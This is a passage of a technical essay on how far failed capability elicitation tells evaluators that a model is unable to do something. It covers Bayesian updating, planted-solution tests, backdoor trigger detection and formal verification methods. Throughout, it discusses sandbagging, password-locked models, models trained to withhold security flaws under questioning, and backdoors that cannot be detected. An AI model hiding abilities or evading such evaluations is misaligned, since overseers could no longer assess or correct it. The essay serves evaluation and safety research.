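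The low fine-tuning scores in the table are hard to reconcile with the near-complete recovery reported by Greenblatt et al. and Le et al. Chance may partly explain the gap. On the locked base model, the five runs that fine-tuned all weights had a standard deviation of 17 points, so some runs must have missed settings of the weights that others found. In another experiment, Niyigaba et al. used four demonstrations to fine-tune a model prompted to underperform. Accuracy on science questions averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Results varied less with sixteen demonstrations. A single failed run on a handful of examples is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

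The training settings may also explain some of the difference. Greenblatt and colleagues got their best results by training on the same few demonstrations many times. Taylor and colleagues did the same and kept the version of the model that scored highest on the evaluation, whereas Niyigaba and colleagues chose all their settings using a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Keeping the best of many versions makes the search stronger, but that version then needs to be tested again on new data.

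More training does not make up for weak demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often did far worse than they did with the password, however many answers were used. They point out that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem is worst for abilities that no available demonstrator has. Even good demonstrations can do harm if they come from another model, because they may disrupt how a reasoning model has learned to work through problems.

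Fine-tuning can also destroy the ability that the evaluator is looking for. *TamperBench* (2026) tested attacks on the weights and internal representations of 21 models and selected the attacks that produced the most harmful answers. At least one attack succeeded against every model while largely preserving its general ability. The benchmark normally rejects attacks that reduce this ability too much. Raising the allowed loss from 10% to 20% made the answers more harmful. With no limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, down from 59%. That version no longer refuses dangerous tasks but may be too damaged to do them. Testing it would make the original model look less capable than it is.

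The opposite error occurs when fine-tuning teaches the model something new and the evaluator mistakes this for recovery. Oak gained 35 points on the hacking exercises after one demonstration, but its password raises its accuracy by only 13. The other 22 points may be new learning, or an ability that the password did not bring out either. On tic-tac-toe, one demonstration took most of the models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always responded in the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. Such gains belong in the estimate if attackers can also fine-tune the model, but they make it too high if attackers can only send prompts. An overestimate is cautious but may lead a developer to restrict a harmless model. Researchers can compare a password-locked model's gain with what the password unlocks, but evaluators of an ordinary model have no such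 comparison.

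## How much a failed search should change one's mind

A failed search is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability if the search would probably have found the capability had it been there. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, quantifies how much stronger.

### The weight of a negative result

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has the capability somewhere in the search space S. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the search finds a capability that is present. Assume for now that the search never reports a capability that is absent, which is reasonable if the evaluator retests every apparent success on fresh questions.

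The search fails if the capability is present and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − d), or if the capability is absent, which has probability 1 − p. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a miss by the total probability of failure:

P(present | search failed) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has the capability, and let d be the probability that the search finds the capability if it is present. Suppose p is 20%. If d is 90%, the probability that the capability is present and the search misses it is 0.02, and the probability that it is absent and the search correctly finds nothing is 0.8. After a failed search, the probability that the capability is present is therefore 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. If d is only 11.1%, the result is 0.178 / 0.978, or about 18%, which is close to the original 20%.

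| Detection rate | Probability after a failed search, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1% | 18% | 47% |
| 30.6% | 15% | 41% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 1.0% |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that the capability is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A failed search multiplies the odds by 1 − d, whatever they were before. Two evaluators who start at 20% and 60% can therefore agree that a failed search with a 90% detection rate divides the odds by ten, although one ends at 2.4% and the other at 13%. Lowering the probability from 20% to below 0.1% requires a detection rate above 99.6%, and lowering it to zero requires a rate of 100%.

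If the search has probability f of reporting a capability the model lacks, the multiplier becomes (1 − d) / (1 − f). When f equals d, the multiplier is 1, so a failed search provides no evidence.

The probability that a capability is absent after a failed search depends on both the search's detection rate and how likely the capability was beforehand. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino et al., 2025) presents SODA, an algorithm that uses gradients to work out which prompt produced a given output, and suggests that a company could use it to answer a false claim that its model wrote something harmful. SODA finds 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps, so if it finds none, the paper concludes "with 90% confidence" that no four-token prompt produced the output. That figure is right only if the probability of such a prompt was about 53% before the search. If other evidence had already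 made such a prompt 95% likely, it would still be 66% likely after the search failed.

### Hiding a solution to see whether the search finds it

To measure a detection rate, researchers need cases where they know that a solution exists. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, create such cases for image classifiers. Their planted-solution test repeats these steps for each image:

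1. Keep every layer of the defended classifier except the last.
2. Generate many random alterations of the image that are well inside the permitted limit, and some that are exactly at the limit.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original image and the mild alterations, and another label to the alterations at the limit. If no such layer separates them perfectly, skip the image. Otherwise, every alteration at the limit is now a successful attack.
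4. Run the attack from the original evaluation on this modified classifier and record whether it succeeds.
5. Try about as many random alterations as the attack tried, and record whether any of them succeeds.

The attack's test score is the share of images on which it succeeds. The earlier layers are unchanged, so anything in them that hinders the attack on the real classifier should also hinder it here. If the random search succeeds about as often as the attack, the test is easy, and a high score is little evidence that the attack is strong.

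Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences and required a score of at least 0.95 to pass. Eleven evaluations failed. For one defence, the attack found a solution on only 4% of images. The evaluators had let some of the classifier's internal statistics change during the attack. Holding these constant and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 brought the score to 1.0, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from about 60% to at most 1%.

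Another defence used a detector to reject altered images, but its evaluators had tested it with an attack that ignored the detector. An attack designed to get past both the classifier and the detector reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test missed two of the 13 original evaluations, all of which had overestimated robustness. In one, the attack tried to change whatever label the classifier gave, which sometimes corrected a wrong label. The modified classifier labels every original image correctly, so the test could not reveal this mistake. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder. They therefore treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation.

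Researchers can make the test harder by training the new layer on a larger number of mild alterations, or easier by planting more solutions. The score therefore partly reflects the chosen difficulty, which is a problem for anyone who wants a detection rate. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds nearly every time. The attack passes if it then does much better than random search. This procedure can reveal a broken attack, but a score of 0.95 reached this way doesn't mean that the attack finds 95% of naturally occurring solutions.

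### Planted solutions in text

In their 2023 study of aligned models, Carlini and colleagues adapted the test to language models. They put up to a million different token sequences in front of each of several short Wikipedia passages and recorded which token GPT-2 would write next. The token after "Barack", for example, is almost always "Obama", but if the text before it is "The first name [", the model will probably close the bracket. They chose rare continuations like the closing bracket, which appeared for about one sequence in a million, and tested whether two search algorithms could find any sequence that produced them.

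Of the two algorithms, ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. When they could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution, the rates rose to 30.6% and 9.5%. If one in a million sequences were a solution, a million random sequences would include one about 63% of the time, although testing them may take far more computation than the algorithms used. Carlini and colleagues had expected GPT-2 to be easier to search than models trained to refuse. The algorithms' failure on GPT-2 is therefore a good reason to distrust them on such models, and a stronger one than success would have been to trust them.

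These attacks are old, so the 11.1% figure should not be applied to every current optimizer. Skapars and colleagues more recently compared algorithms on a small model with 33 million weights. They fed it random prompts of one to ten tokens and tested how often each algorithm could reconstruct the prompt from the model's scores for every possible next token. SODA recovered 79.5% of the prompts exactly. The next best algorithm recovered 19.7%, Greedy Coordinate Gradient 11.8% and ARCA 10.1%.

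The average for SODA conceals large differences between models and prompt lengths:

| Model | 1 token | 4 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million weights | 100% | 99.4% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 100% | 98.9% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 100% | 74.1% | 2.9% | 0% |

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that the model has the capability. Using the average search success rate of 79.5%, the evaluator would lower that probability to about 5% after a failed search. If the trigger was ten tokens long, the correct figure would be about 18% for TinyStories and almost exactly 20% for Qwen.

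SODA also had more information than a capability search would. It received the complete list of next-token scores, which practically identifies the original prompt, but an evaluator who doesn't know how to elicit a capability has no record of the scores the model would produce. When the algorithms received only 25 tokens of output text, SODA recovered 3.6% of the prompts and Greedy Coordinate Gradient recovered 1.7%. These rates understate how well the algorithms would do in a capability search, because Skapars and colleagues counted a different prompt as a failure even if it produced the same text.

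The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge raised a similar question about what to count. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone trains a model to show in response to a secret trigger. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), contestants received 100 target texts, each with ten planted triggers, and had to find the triggers for 80 of them. The organisers scored how closely the answers resembled the planted triggers and how often they made the model produce the target text. In experiments on this task, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best resemblance score of about 0.17, against 0.14 for random guesses, although the answers did much better at producing the target text.

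A capability evaluation should count any prompt that brings out the whole ability as a detection, even if it doesn't resemble the planted one. A prompt that only forces one fixed text may do nothing on other tasks, so it should not count. How often a search finds prompts that force particular texts could therefore greatly overstate how often it would unlock an ability.

The detection rate also depends on how much computation the evaluator uses. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a gradient search that reconstructs a prompt from the model's activations. Doubling the number of steps and considering five times as many candidate tokens raised exact recovery from 66.9% to 97.5%. The setting that used the least computation recovered 35% of prompts from general web text and 10% from Wikipedia. A detection rate is useful in Bayes' rule only if it comes from the same search,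 with the same amount of computation, that the evaluator ran on the real model. Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that text optimizers still lack the standard implementations and comparisons that would let evaluators compare results across studies, so evaluators will usually have to measure the rate themselves.

### Why repeating a search adds less than it seems

An evaluator might try to make up for a weak search by running it many times. If the model has the capability and each run has an independent 11.1% chance of finding it, ten runs will all miss it with probability 0.889¹⁰, or about 31%. Ten failures would then lower the probability that the model has the capability from 20% to about 7%.

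But a detection rate of 11.1% can also mean that the search always finds 11.1% of capabilities and never finds the rest. Ten runs then miss as often as one, 88.9% of the time, so the probability that the model has the capability stays at 18%. Running the search once on each test case cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Repeated SODA searches can depend strongly on one another. With the settings that Skapars and colleagues used on their smallest model, SODA makes no random choices during the first 1,500 steps, so ten searches of 1,000 steps would use ten times the compute of one search and give the same result. Longer searches restart from random points but keep the same surrogate objective and the same way of choosing tokens. If the successful prompt scores badly on the surrogate, or the surrogate's gradients are misleading, every restart may miss the prompt for the same reason.

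Evaluators can measure the dependence between runs by repeating the whole procedure, restarts included, on each planted case. If each run has an 11.1% chance of finding a planted capability, ten independent runs would find 69% of the capabilities at least once. If the ten runs together find only 20%, the detection rate to use is 20%. Ten failures on the real model would then lower the probability that it has the capability from 20% to about 17%.

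Using a different method can help more than another run of the same one. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compared repeating one prompt with feeding each of the model's outputs back in as the next prompt. On Qwen-3, the feedback method found triggers in 10 of 142 rounds, while repeating the prompt found none. Both methods found nothing on one of the six backdoored models. Two methods that each miss 40% of capabilities will together miss 16% if their failures are independent, but 40% if they miss the same ones. Multiplying their separate miss rates could therefore make the combined search look much better than it is, so the evaluator has to test both methods on the same planted cases.

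### From planted capabilities to natural ones

Suppose a search finds 90% of planted capabilities. An evaluator who uses that figure for a real model is assuming that the search would find naturally hidden capabilities about as often. Researchers can't easily check this assumption because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, there are only a few known natural cases in which elicitation failed.

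Researchers can check whether a detection rate measured on one kind of planted case holds for another, and often it does not. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way of reading a planted trigger from the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The simplest version ranked a trigger token first in 11 of 12 runs on one small model and in all three on another. It failed in all nine runs on three further models. A corrected version succeeded every time on two of those three, but the researchers never ran it on the third, which was the largest. Testing only the first two models would have given the simple version a detection rate of about 93%.

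How much a negative scan should lower one's estimate also depends on the kind of trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner that gets a model to reveal memorised examples from the data used to plant its backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 41 cases, the true detection rate for this type of backdoor could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%, so a negative scan would lower a starting probability of 20% to between 1% and 6%. According to the same analysis, the scanner may miss backdoors whose triggers depend on context, or that an attacker has trained not to respond to near misses. A capability that arose in ordinary training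 might leave no memorised examples for the scanner to find.

*ToxScreen* (2026) reports that trying candidate words one by one can recover a single-token trigger, but that triggers defined by meaning can be recovered only as a general class. In one model with "Joe Biden" as the planted trigger, the names of other presidents also set off the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers defined by meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028, by optimizing changes to the activations. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

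Researchers also can't plant an ability that nobody knows how to bring out, so any measured rate leaves out the hardest cases. Redwood Research argues that a few varied test cases might largely settle its other worry, that natural underperformance responds differently from the built-in kind. It expects, on theoretical grounds, that fine-tuning will remove underperformance however it arose, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn and training rewards following it. If fine-tuning works on test models that underperform in very different ways, this supports the theory, and the evaluator can rely less on how closely any one of them resembles the real model. This argument seems right, but it doesn't help with abilities that nobody can elicit, and it depends on the varied cases actually being hard.

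Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that many existing test models are too easy to unlock. If a few prompts can unlock a model, success doesn't show that the elicitation method was strong. They trained a harder test model from Qwen-3.6-35B. It looks for security flaws in code, reports those that a smaller model would also find, and withholds the others. They then trained it to keep withholding them under repeated questioning and after further fine-tuning. The table shows how many of the withheld flaws each method recovered from this model and from a password-locked version. The original Qwen model reported 71% of these flaws when simply asked.

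| Elicitation method | Password-locked model | Harder test model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 0.7% | 0% |
| One solved example in the prompt | 13.7% | 0% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 3.3% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of questioning by the smaller model | 39.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated conversations | 31.4% | 3.3% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations in pirate style | 41.8% | 2.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the smaller model's answers to hard cases | 61.4% | 7.8% |

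The harder model still had the ability. In its private reasoning, it identified the flaws about as often as the original model did, but it left them out of its answers. An evaluator who had seen only the password-locked results might have expected the last method to recover most of a hidden ability, but it recovered almost none of the harder model's.

Finke and colleagues designed their model to resist most of these methods, so its low scores are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for natural models. But after 512 steps of fine-tuning on unrelated conversations, eight times the amount in the table, the model stopped withholding and reported 40% of the hard flaws. Finke and colleagues did not try a search over activations. A natural capability may be easier to find than one a model was trained to protect, or it may be harder to find than any that researchers know how to plant. Testing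 on censored language models is one way to learn more. Finke and colleagues mention these as a natural case because the knowledge they withhold is real and nobody implanted it for the test.

An evaluator can include this uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose a search finds 90% of planted capabilities, and the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the rate for natural ones is 90% or 10%. The evaluator would then use the average, 50%, and a failed search would lower a starting probability of 20% to 11%, rather than to the 2.4% implied by a 90% rate. Testing the search on a hundred more password-locked models would make the 90% estimate more precise but give little reason to change the even odds between the two rates. Tests on models whose abilities are hidden in other ways could change those odds.

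## What a real certificate of inability would require

A certificate of inability needs a method that computes the upper bound U directly, so that the true ability A(S) must lie between the optimizer's best score M and U. A failed search cannot prove inability if the search method's detection rate is below 100%.

### Bounding the maximum from above

Suppose a network has one input x, between 0 and 1, and two hidden units. One unit computes max(0, x) and the other max(0, 1 − x), using ReLU, a standard neural network function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The network's output is the sum of the two units. Neither x nor 1 − x is negative in this range, so the output is x + (1 − x), which always equals 1.

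Interval bound propagation works through the network layer by layer and records only the lowest and highest value each number could have. Since x lies between 0 and 1, so do 1 − x and both units. The sum of the two units therefore lies between 0 and 2, which proves that the output never exceeds 2.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds b. If the inputs lie in intervals with midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outputs lie in intervals with midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs. In the example, adding two units that each have midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.5 gives midpoint 1 and half-width 1, which is the interval from 0 to 2. The whole calculation takes about as much computation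 as running the network twice.

The bound of 2 is sound, meaning the true maximum cannot be higher. It is also loose, because the true maximum is 1. The method added the highest values of the two units, although one requires x = 1 and the other requires x = 0. The loose bound would still be a certificate if only outputs of 3 or more were dangerous. But if outputs of 1.5 or more were dangerous, the evaluator could not use it to show that the network is harmless, even though it is.

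Splitting the input range tightens the bound. For x between 0 and 0.25, the first unit is at most 0.25 and the second at most 1, so the output is at most 1.25. For x between 0.25 and 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 0.75, which also add up to 1.25. The other two quarters give the same total, so the output is at most 1.25 over the whole range. Branch-and-bound automates this by computing a bound for a region, discarding the region if the bound is below the threshold, and otherwise splitting it and repeating. If it finds an input that reaches the threshold, it stops, because the claim is false.

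The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each of ten inputs needed splitting into four, there would be 4¹⁰ pieces, or about a million. A single token's embedding may have 4,096 dimensions, and splitting each of them into four would give about 10²⁴⁶⁶ pieces.

Better methods need fewer splits because they track how the numbers in a network depend on each other. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes one called CROWN, which bounds the output by linear formulas in the original input. In the two-unit network, the formula is x + (1 − x). The x cancels, so CROWN proves the exact maximum of 1 without any splits. Its bounds become loose when a unit's input z can be either negative or positive. If z lies between −1 and 1, for example, CROWN replaces max(0, z) with the upper bound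 (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 this bound is 0.5, but the true value is 0.

These errors build up from layer to layer, and large language models often have dozens of layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for some intermediate values in networks that recognize handwritten digits. The final bounds moved by about 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by 750 to 800 in a six-layer one.

Developers can train a network so that its bounds are tight. Gowal and colleagues did this for image classifiers and proved that one has an error rate of at most 2.23% on handwritten digits when every pixel can change by up to 0.1. But on a shrunken version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, they could certify correct answers for only about 6% of the images, even though each pixel could change by no more than 1/255. Random guessing would get 0.1% of the images right.

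### Exact solvers and randomized smoothing

An exact solver always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time. Tjeng and colleagues, whose exact results showed how many successful alterations a gradient attack had missed, translate the network into linear constraints with on-off switches. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. Its output y must satisfy

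y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a),

where the switch a is either 0 or 1. Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0, which are the two ways a ReLU can behave. The solver then looks for values that satisfy every constraint and also bring the score up to the threshold. It either finds such an input or proves that there is none.

With n undecided units, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of switches. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with prototype networks for a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network had 300 units, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, but they still proved several properties, such as that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Their solver could ignore many of the units, which removed most of the combinations.

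Tjeng and colleagues later verified properties of image classifiers with over 100,000 units. They considered only slight alterations to a given image, under which most units stay on or stay off, so the solver had to consider both states for only a few. On one digit classifier, it averaged two cases and 3.5 seconds per image. When the researchers instead calculated the units' ranges over all possible images, the averages rose to 650 cases and 58 seconds. A claim about every prompt isn't limited to slight alterations of one input, so a solver couldn't narrow the ranges this way.

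Even an exact proof usually describes a network that calculates without rounding. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) therefore proves some of its claims with a small margin, to allow for rounding errors in the program that actually runs. Language models often run at much lower precision than the networks in that paper, so they would need a larger margin.

Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee by changing the system. The developer adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has probability p, which is more than one half. Then no alteration to the input shorter than

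σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.64.

This works for networks of any size, because the developer only has to run them. The developer estimates p from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. The guarantee also covers only the version with noise. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the noise, and a jailbreak prompt may be much farther from the tested prompt than the guaranteed distance.

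### What worst-case hardness implies

Katz and colleagues prove that verifying simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. To claim that a model lacks a capability is to claim that no input brings it out. Most computer scientists expect that some true claims of this kind have no short proof. If they are right, nobody could write down a usable certificate for those claims.

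Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study the corresponding question for transformers that read a text and return a single number. They ask whether any text makes the model return 1. The answer depends on what kind of model the algorithm has to handle:

- For one class of idealised transformers that can read texts of any length, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for all of them.
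- If the text has a maximum length, an algorithm can try every text. The problem is then NP-complete or harder, depending on how the length limit is written down.
- If the model calculates with a fixed number of bits, the problem is decidable even for texts of any length, but some cases take at least exponential time.

*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that the general problem is also undecidable for state space models, an alternative to transformers. Real language models have limited context windows and fixed precision, so whether some prompt makes them produce a given output is decidable, but trying every prompt would take far too long.

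If NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists assume, these results rule out a fast method that gives a correct answer for every network in the class. They don't rule out methods that are never wrong but sometimes return "unknown", as Sälzer and colleagues point out. They also don't show that any particular model is hard to verify. If the weights of a model's last layer were all zero, it would give every token the same score whatever the prompt, and proving this would take one line. Katz and colleagues could verify the aircraft networks, which were much more complex than that.

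A developer could therefore reasonably hope to build a model that is easy to verify, but there is no comparable reason to expect the same of a language model trained only to perform well.

### The largest models certified so far

Verification researchers compare their tools at a yearly competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Memory limits these tools in practice. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the standard programs must fit both the weights and the coefficients of the bounds in a single processor's memory, and they show how to spread some of this data across several processors.

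Researchers have proved results about language models, which are much larger networks, by making narrower claims. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a single prompt breaks a fixed rule, and does this for five models with 4 to 70 billion weights. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so its possible responses form a tree in which each branch has a known probability. BEAVER explores the most probable branches first and checks each finished response against the rule. Suppose it has found responses with a total probability of 60% that obey the rule and 5% that break it. The remaining 35% has not been checked, so the probability of breaking the rule must lie between 5% and 40%.

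The tests of BEAVER limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens. One test ran Llama-3.3-70B on 300 prompts designed to bring out toxic text. BEAVER proved that 279 of them were risky, meaning that the model produces toxic text more than 10% of the time, and that one was safe. It left the other 20 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes. The model may still produce toxic text up to 10% of the time on a "safe" prompt, and the proof does not carry over to a prompt that differs by one word. A proof of inability would have to cover every prompt, and this method also needs more computation as responses get longer.

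In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do cover a whole region of inputs at once, for versions of GPT-2 with 124 and 355 million weights. They prove, for example, that an attention head still gives the most weight to the same token after any small change to the embeddings. In GPT-2 small, they tested two heads that earlier researchers had said play the same role. For the smallest change they tested, they could certify one head on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one sentence.

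Each region contains only one real prompt, the original, because changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are, according to Zhang and colleagues, only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. The larger model took about 45 minutes per case, and they certified 41% of cases, although random tests and gradient attacks found no counterexample in 91%. For layers beyond the first, they estimated part of the error by sampling and multiplied that estimate by a safety factor, so those certificates are not complete proofs.

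Uddin and colleagues come closest to certifying the absence of a capability. They edit a network to remove one skill, then prove that this skill is gone and another remains for every input in a region. Their largest network is a small transformer with standard components. In one two-input network, an edit appeared to have removed the skill at all 40,401 points of a test grid and at 300 random inputs. The exact solver then found an input where the skill survived, in a strip 0.0006 wide between the grid points. They also found skills that survived this way in networks that nobody had designed to hide them, but only in three of the several hundred they searched.

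### The specification problem

All of these methods need a formal predicate, a rule that a computer can apply to decide whether an output counts as a success. For a multiplication task, the rule could be that the answer equals the product of the two numbers. Nobody can write a rule about text that decides whether a response would help someone design a pathogen, because that depends on what the reader already knows, what equipment they have and how the organism would behave.

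Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program is secure. They therefore fix a rule for each test and prove claims about that rule. For privacy, the model breaks the rule if its response contains one of 3,294 Enron email addresses. A model that wrote the same address with "at" and "dot" would reveal it without breaking the rule.

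An evaluator could use a trained classifier to decide which text counts as dangerous biology. The certificate would then show that no prompt gets the model to write text that the classifier flags. The model might still give dangerous advice in a cipher, or describe a dangerous method that the classifier does not recognise. A stricter classifier would catch some of these cases, but if it flagged any competent discussion of biology, no useful model could obtain the certificate.

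It may be possible to choose a narrower skill that can be specified exactly and that the dangerous task requires. If the model provably lacks that skill, it cannot do the task. But someone still has to show that every route to the harm requires the skill. This is the extrapolation premise again, and no verifier can prove it because it is a claim about how attacks work in the world.

The set of allowed inputs needs a formal description too. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that proving a claim about all inputs is feasible only when a compact rule, such as a grammar, describes them and a method can exploit the rule's structure. "Every text of up to n tokens" is little help to a verifier, because the number of texts grows exponentially with n. A model that uses tools also receives web pages, files and error messages, so the description would have to cover everything these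 might contain.

### Limits from design, size and training data

Some limits follow from how a model is built. A model with a context window of 4,000 tokens cannot, in a single call, detect that the last page of a 400-page document contradicts the first. This is a valid certificate, and it doesn't require examining the weights. But it no longer applies if a scaffold has the model take notes on each part and then compares the notes.

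Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved less obvious limits by comparing transformers with logical circuits. A typical theorem shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve a certain problem in a single pass for inputs of every length. Some of these proofs assume unproven conjectures. A particular model might still solve every case short enough to matter in practice. Written reasoning also weakens such limits, because the model makes another pass for every token it writes. Sälzer and colleagues cite proofs that idealised transformers with a separate part for generating text can carry out any computation that a computer can. To use one of these theorems to argue inability, an evaluator would also have to show that the dangerous task requires the computation the model cannot do.

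Size limits how much a model can store. If the weights take up B bits, there are at most 2ᴮ different models of that kind. A random text of K bits has 2ᴷ equally likely versions, so the chance that at least one of these models would reproduce it from a fixed prompt is at most 2ᴮ⁻ᴷ. A small enough model therefore cannot have memorised a long enough random text. But this limit cannot rule out dangerous knowledge, because instructions of 5,000 tokens contain at most about 83,000 bits, while eight billion weights of 16 bits each hold 128 billion bits, over a million times as much.

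A developer might instead argue that the model never saw the relevant information. This argument can amount to a proof if the information is random. If a computer generates a random 128-bit key after training, and nobody gives the model any information about it, each guess is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, however capable the model is.

Because dangerous knowledge isn't random, a model trained without any texts on a certain poison may still be able to work out how to make it from general chemistry. A user can also paste the missing texts into the prompt or fine-tune the model on them. The developer also has to be sure the texts are absent, which means sorting an enormous collection with an imperfect filter. Excluding data can make an ability much less likely, especially when the task depends on many obscure facts, but it doesn't set an upper bound on what the model can infer.

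Certified unlearning has a similar gap. Uddin and colleagues explain that it guarantees a model is statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data. The certified model may therefore still have an ability if the retrained model would have it.

### Proofs from an explanation of the model

Understanding how a network computes its answers may help researchers shorten a proof. If they can show that only the largest number in a list affects the output, for instance, they don't have to check every list separately. Uddin and colleagues describe earlier work on such "compact proofs", which establish a minimum accuracy over all inputs for models with few possible inputs.

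A proof of inability instead needs an upper limit on how well the model can perform. The same approach could in principle provide one, but it would require a more complete explanation of the model. Researchers may need to understand only the parts that do a task to prove that the model can do it. A proof of inability also requires them to bound the effect of every part they don't understand, which is still most of the network in a large language model, because any of those parts might contain the ability.

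Even complete access to the weights may not be enough to certify that a model lacks a capability. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that two simple classes of model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient algorithm can detect, even by reading the weights. The classes are random ReLU networks with one hidden layer and models built on random Fourier features. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices and planted patterns are hard to solve.

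### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Showing that a harmful output is very improbable requires less than proving inability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) starts with the simplest method, sampling many responses to one prompt and counting the harmful ones. As with random tests of prompts, this takes many samples when the probability is very small. By the paper's formula, showing with 99% confidence that the probability is at most one in a million would take over five million responses, all harmless.

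The result also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. In one example, the same model and prompt produced no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. An evaluator who tests only the lower setting may therefore report a limit that does not hold for a user who raises the temperature.

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a rare output with far fewer samples than drawing from the original model would require. The evaluator samples responses from an altered model that produces harmful text more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of one in a million in the original model and one in ten in the altered model. It will appear in about 100 of 1,000 samples. Each appearance counts as 0.000001 / 0.1, or 0.00001, so the average over all 1,000 samples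 is one in a million, the same as the original probability. But if the altered model rarely writes some other kind of harmful response, the samples will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low without the evaluator being able to tell from the samples.

Nazeri and colleagues note that earlier estimates of rare harmful outputs, by Wu and Hilton and by Jones and others, come without any guarantee of accuracy. Their own method changes the activations to steer the model towards harmful responses, then adds up the probabilities that the original model gives to the harmful responses it finds. This sum is guaranteed not to exceed the true probability of harm, even if the steering works badly.

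A claim of inability, however, needs an upper bound on the probability of a harmful response. For short responses to a single prompt, BEAVER computes one by also adding up the probabilities of responses it has proved harmless. For many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sample from a fixed collection and calculate a confidence interval. An evaluator could use the same approach to argue that ordinary users will rarely see a harmful response, but the result would not cover an attacker who chooses prompts differently.

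## What a safety case can claim from a negative result

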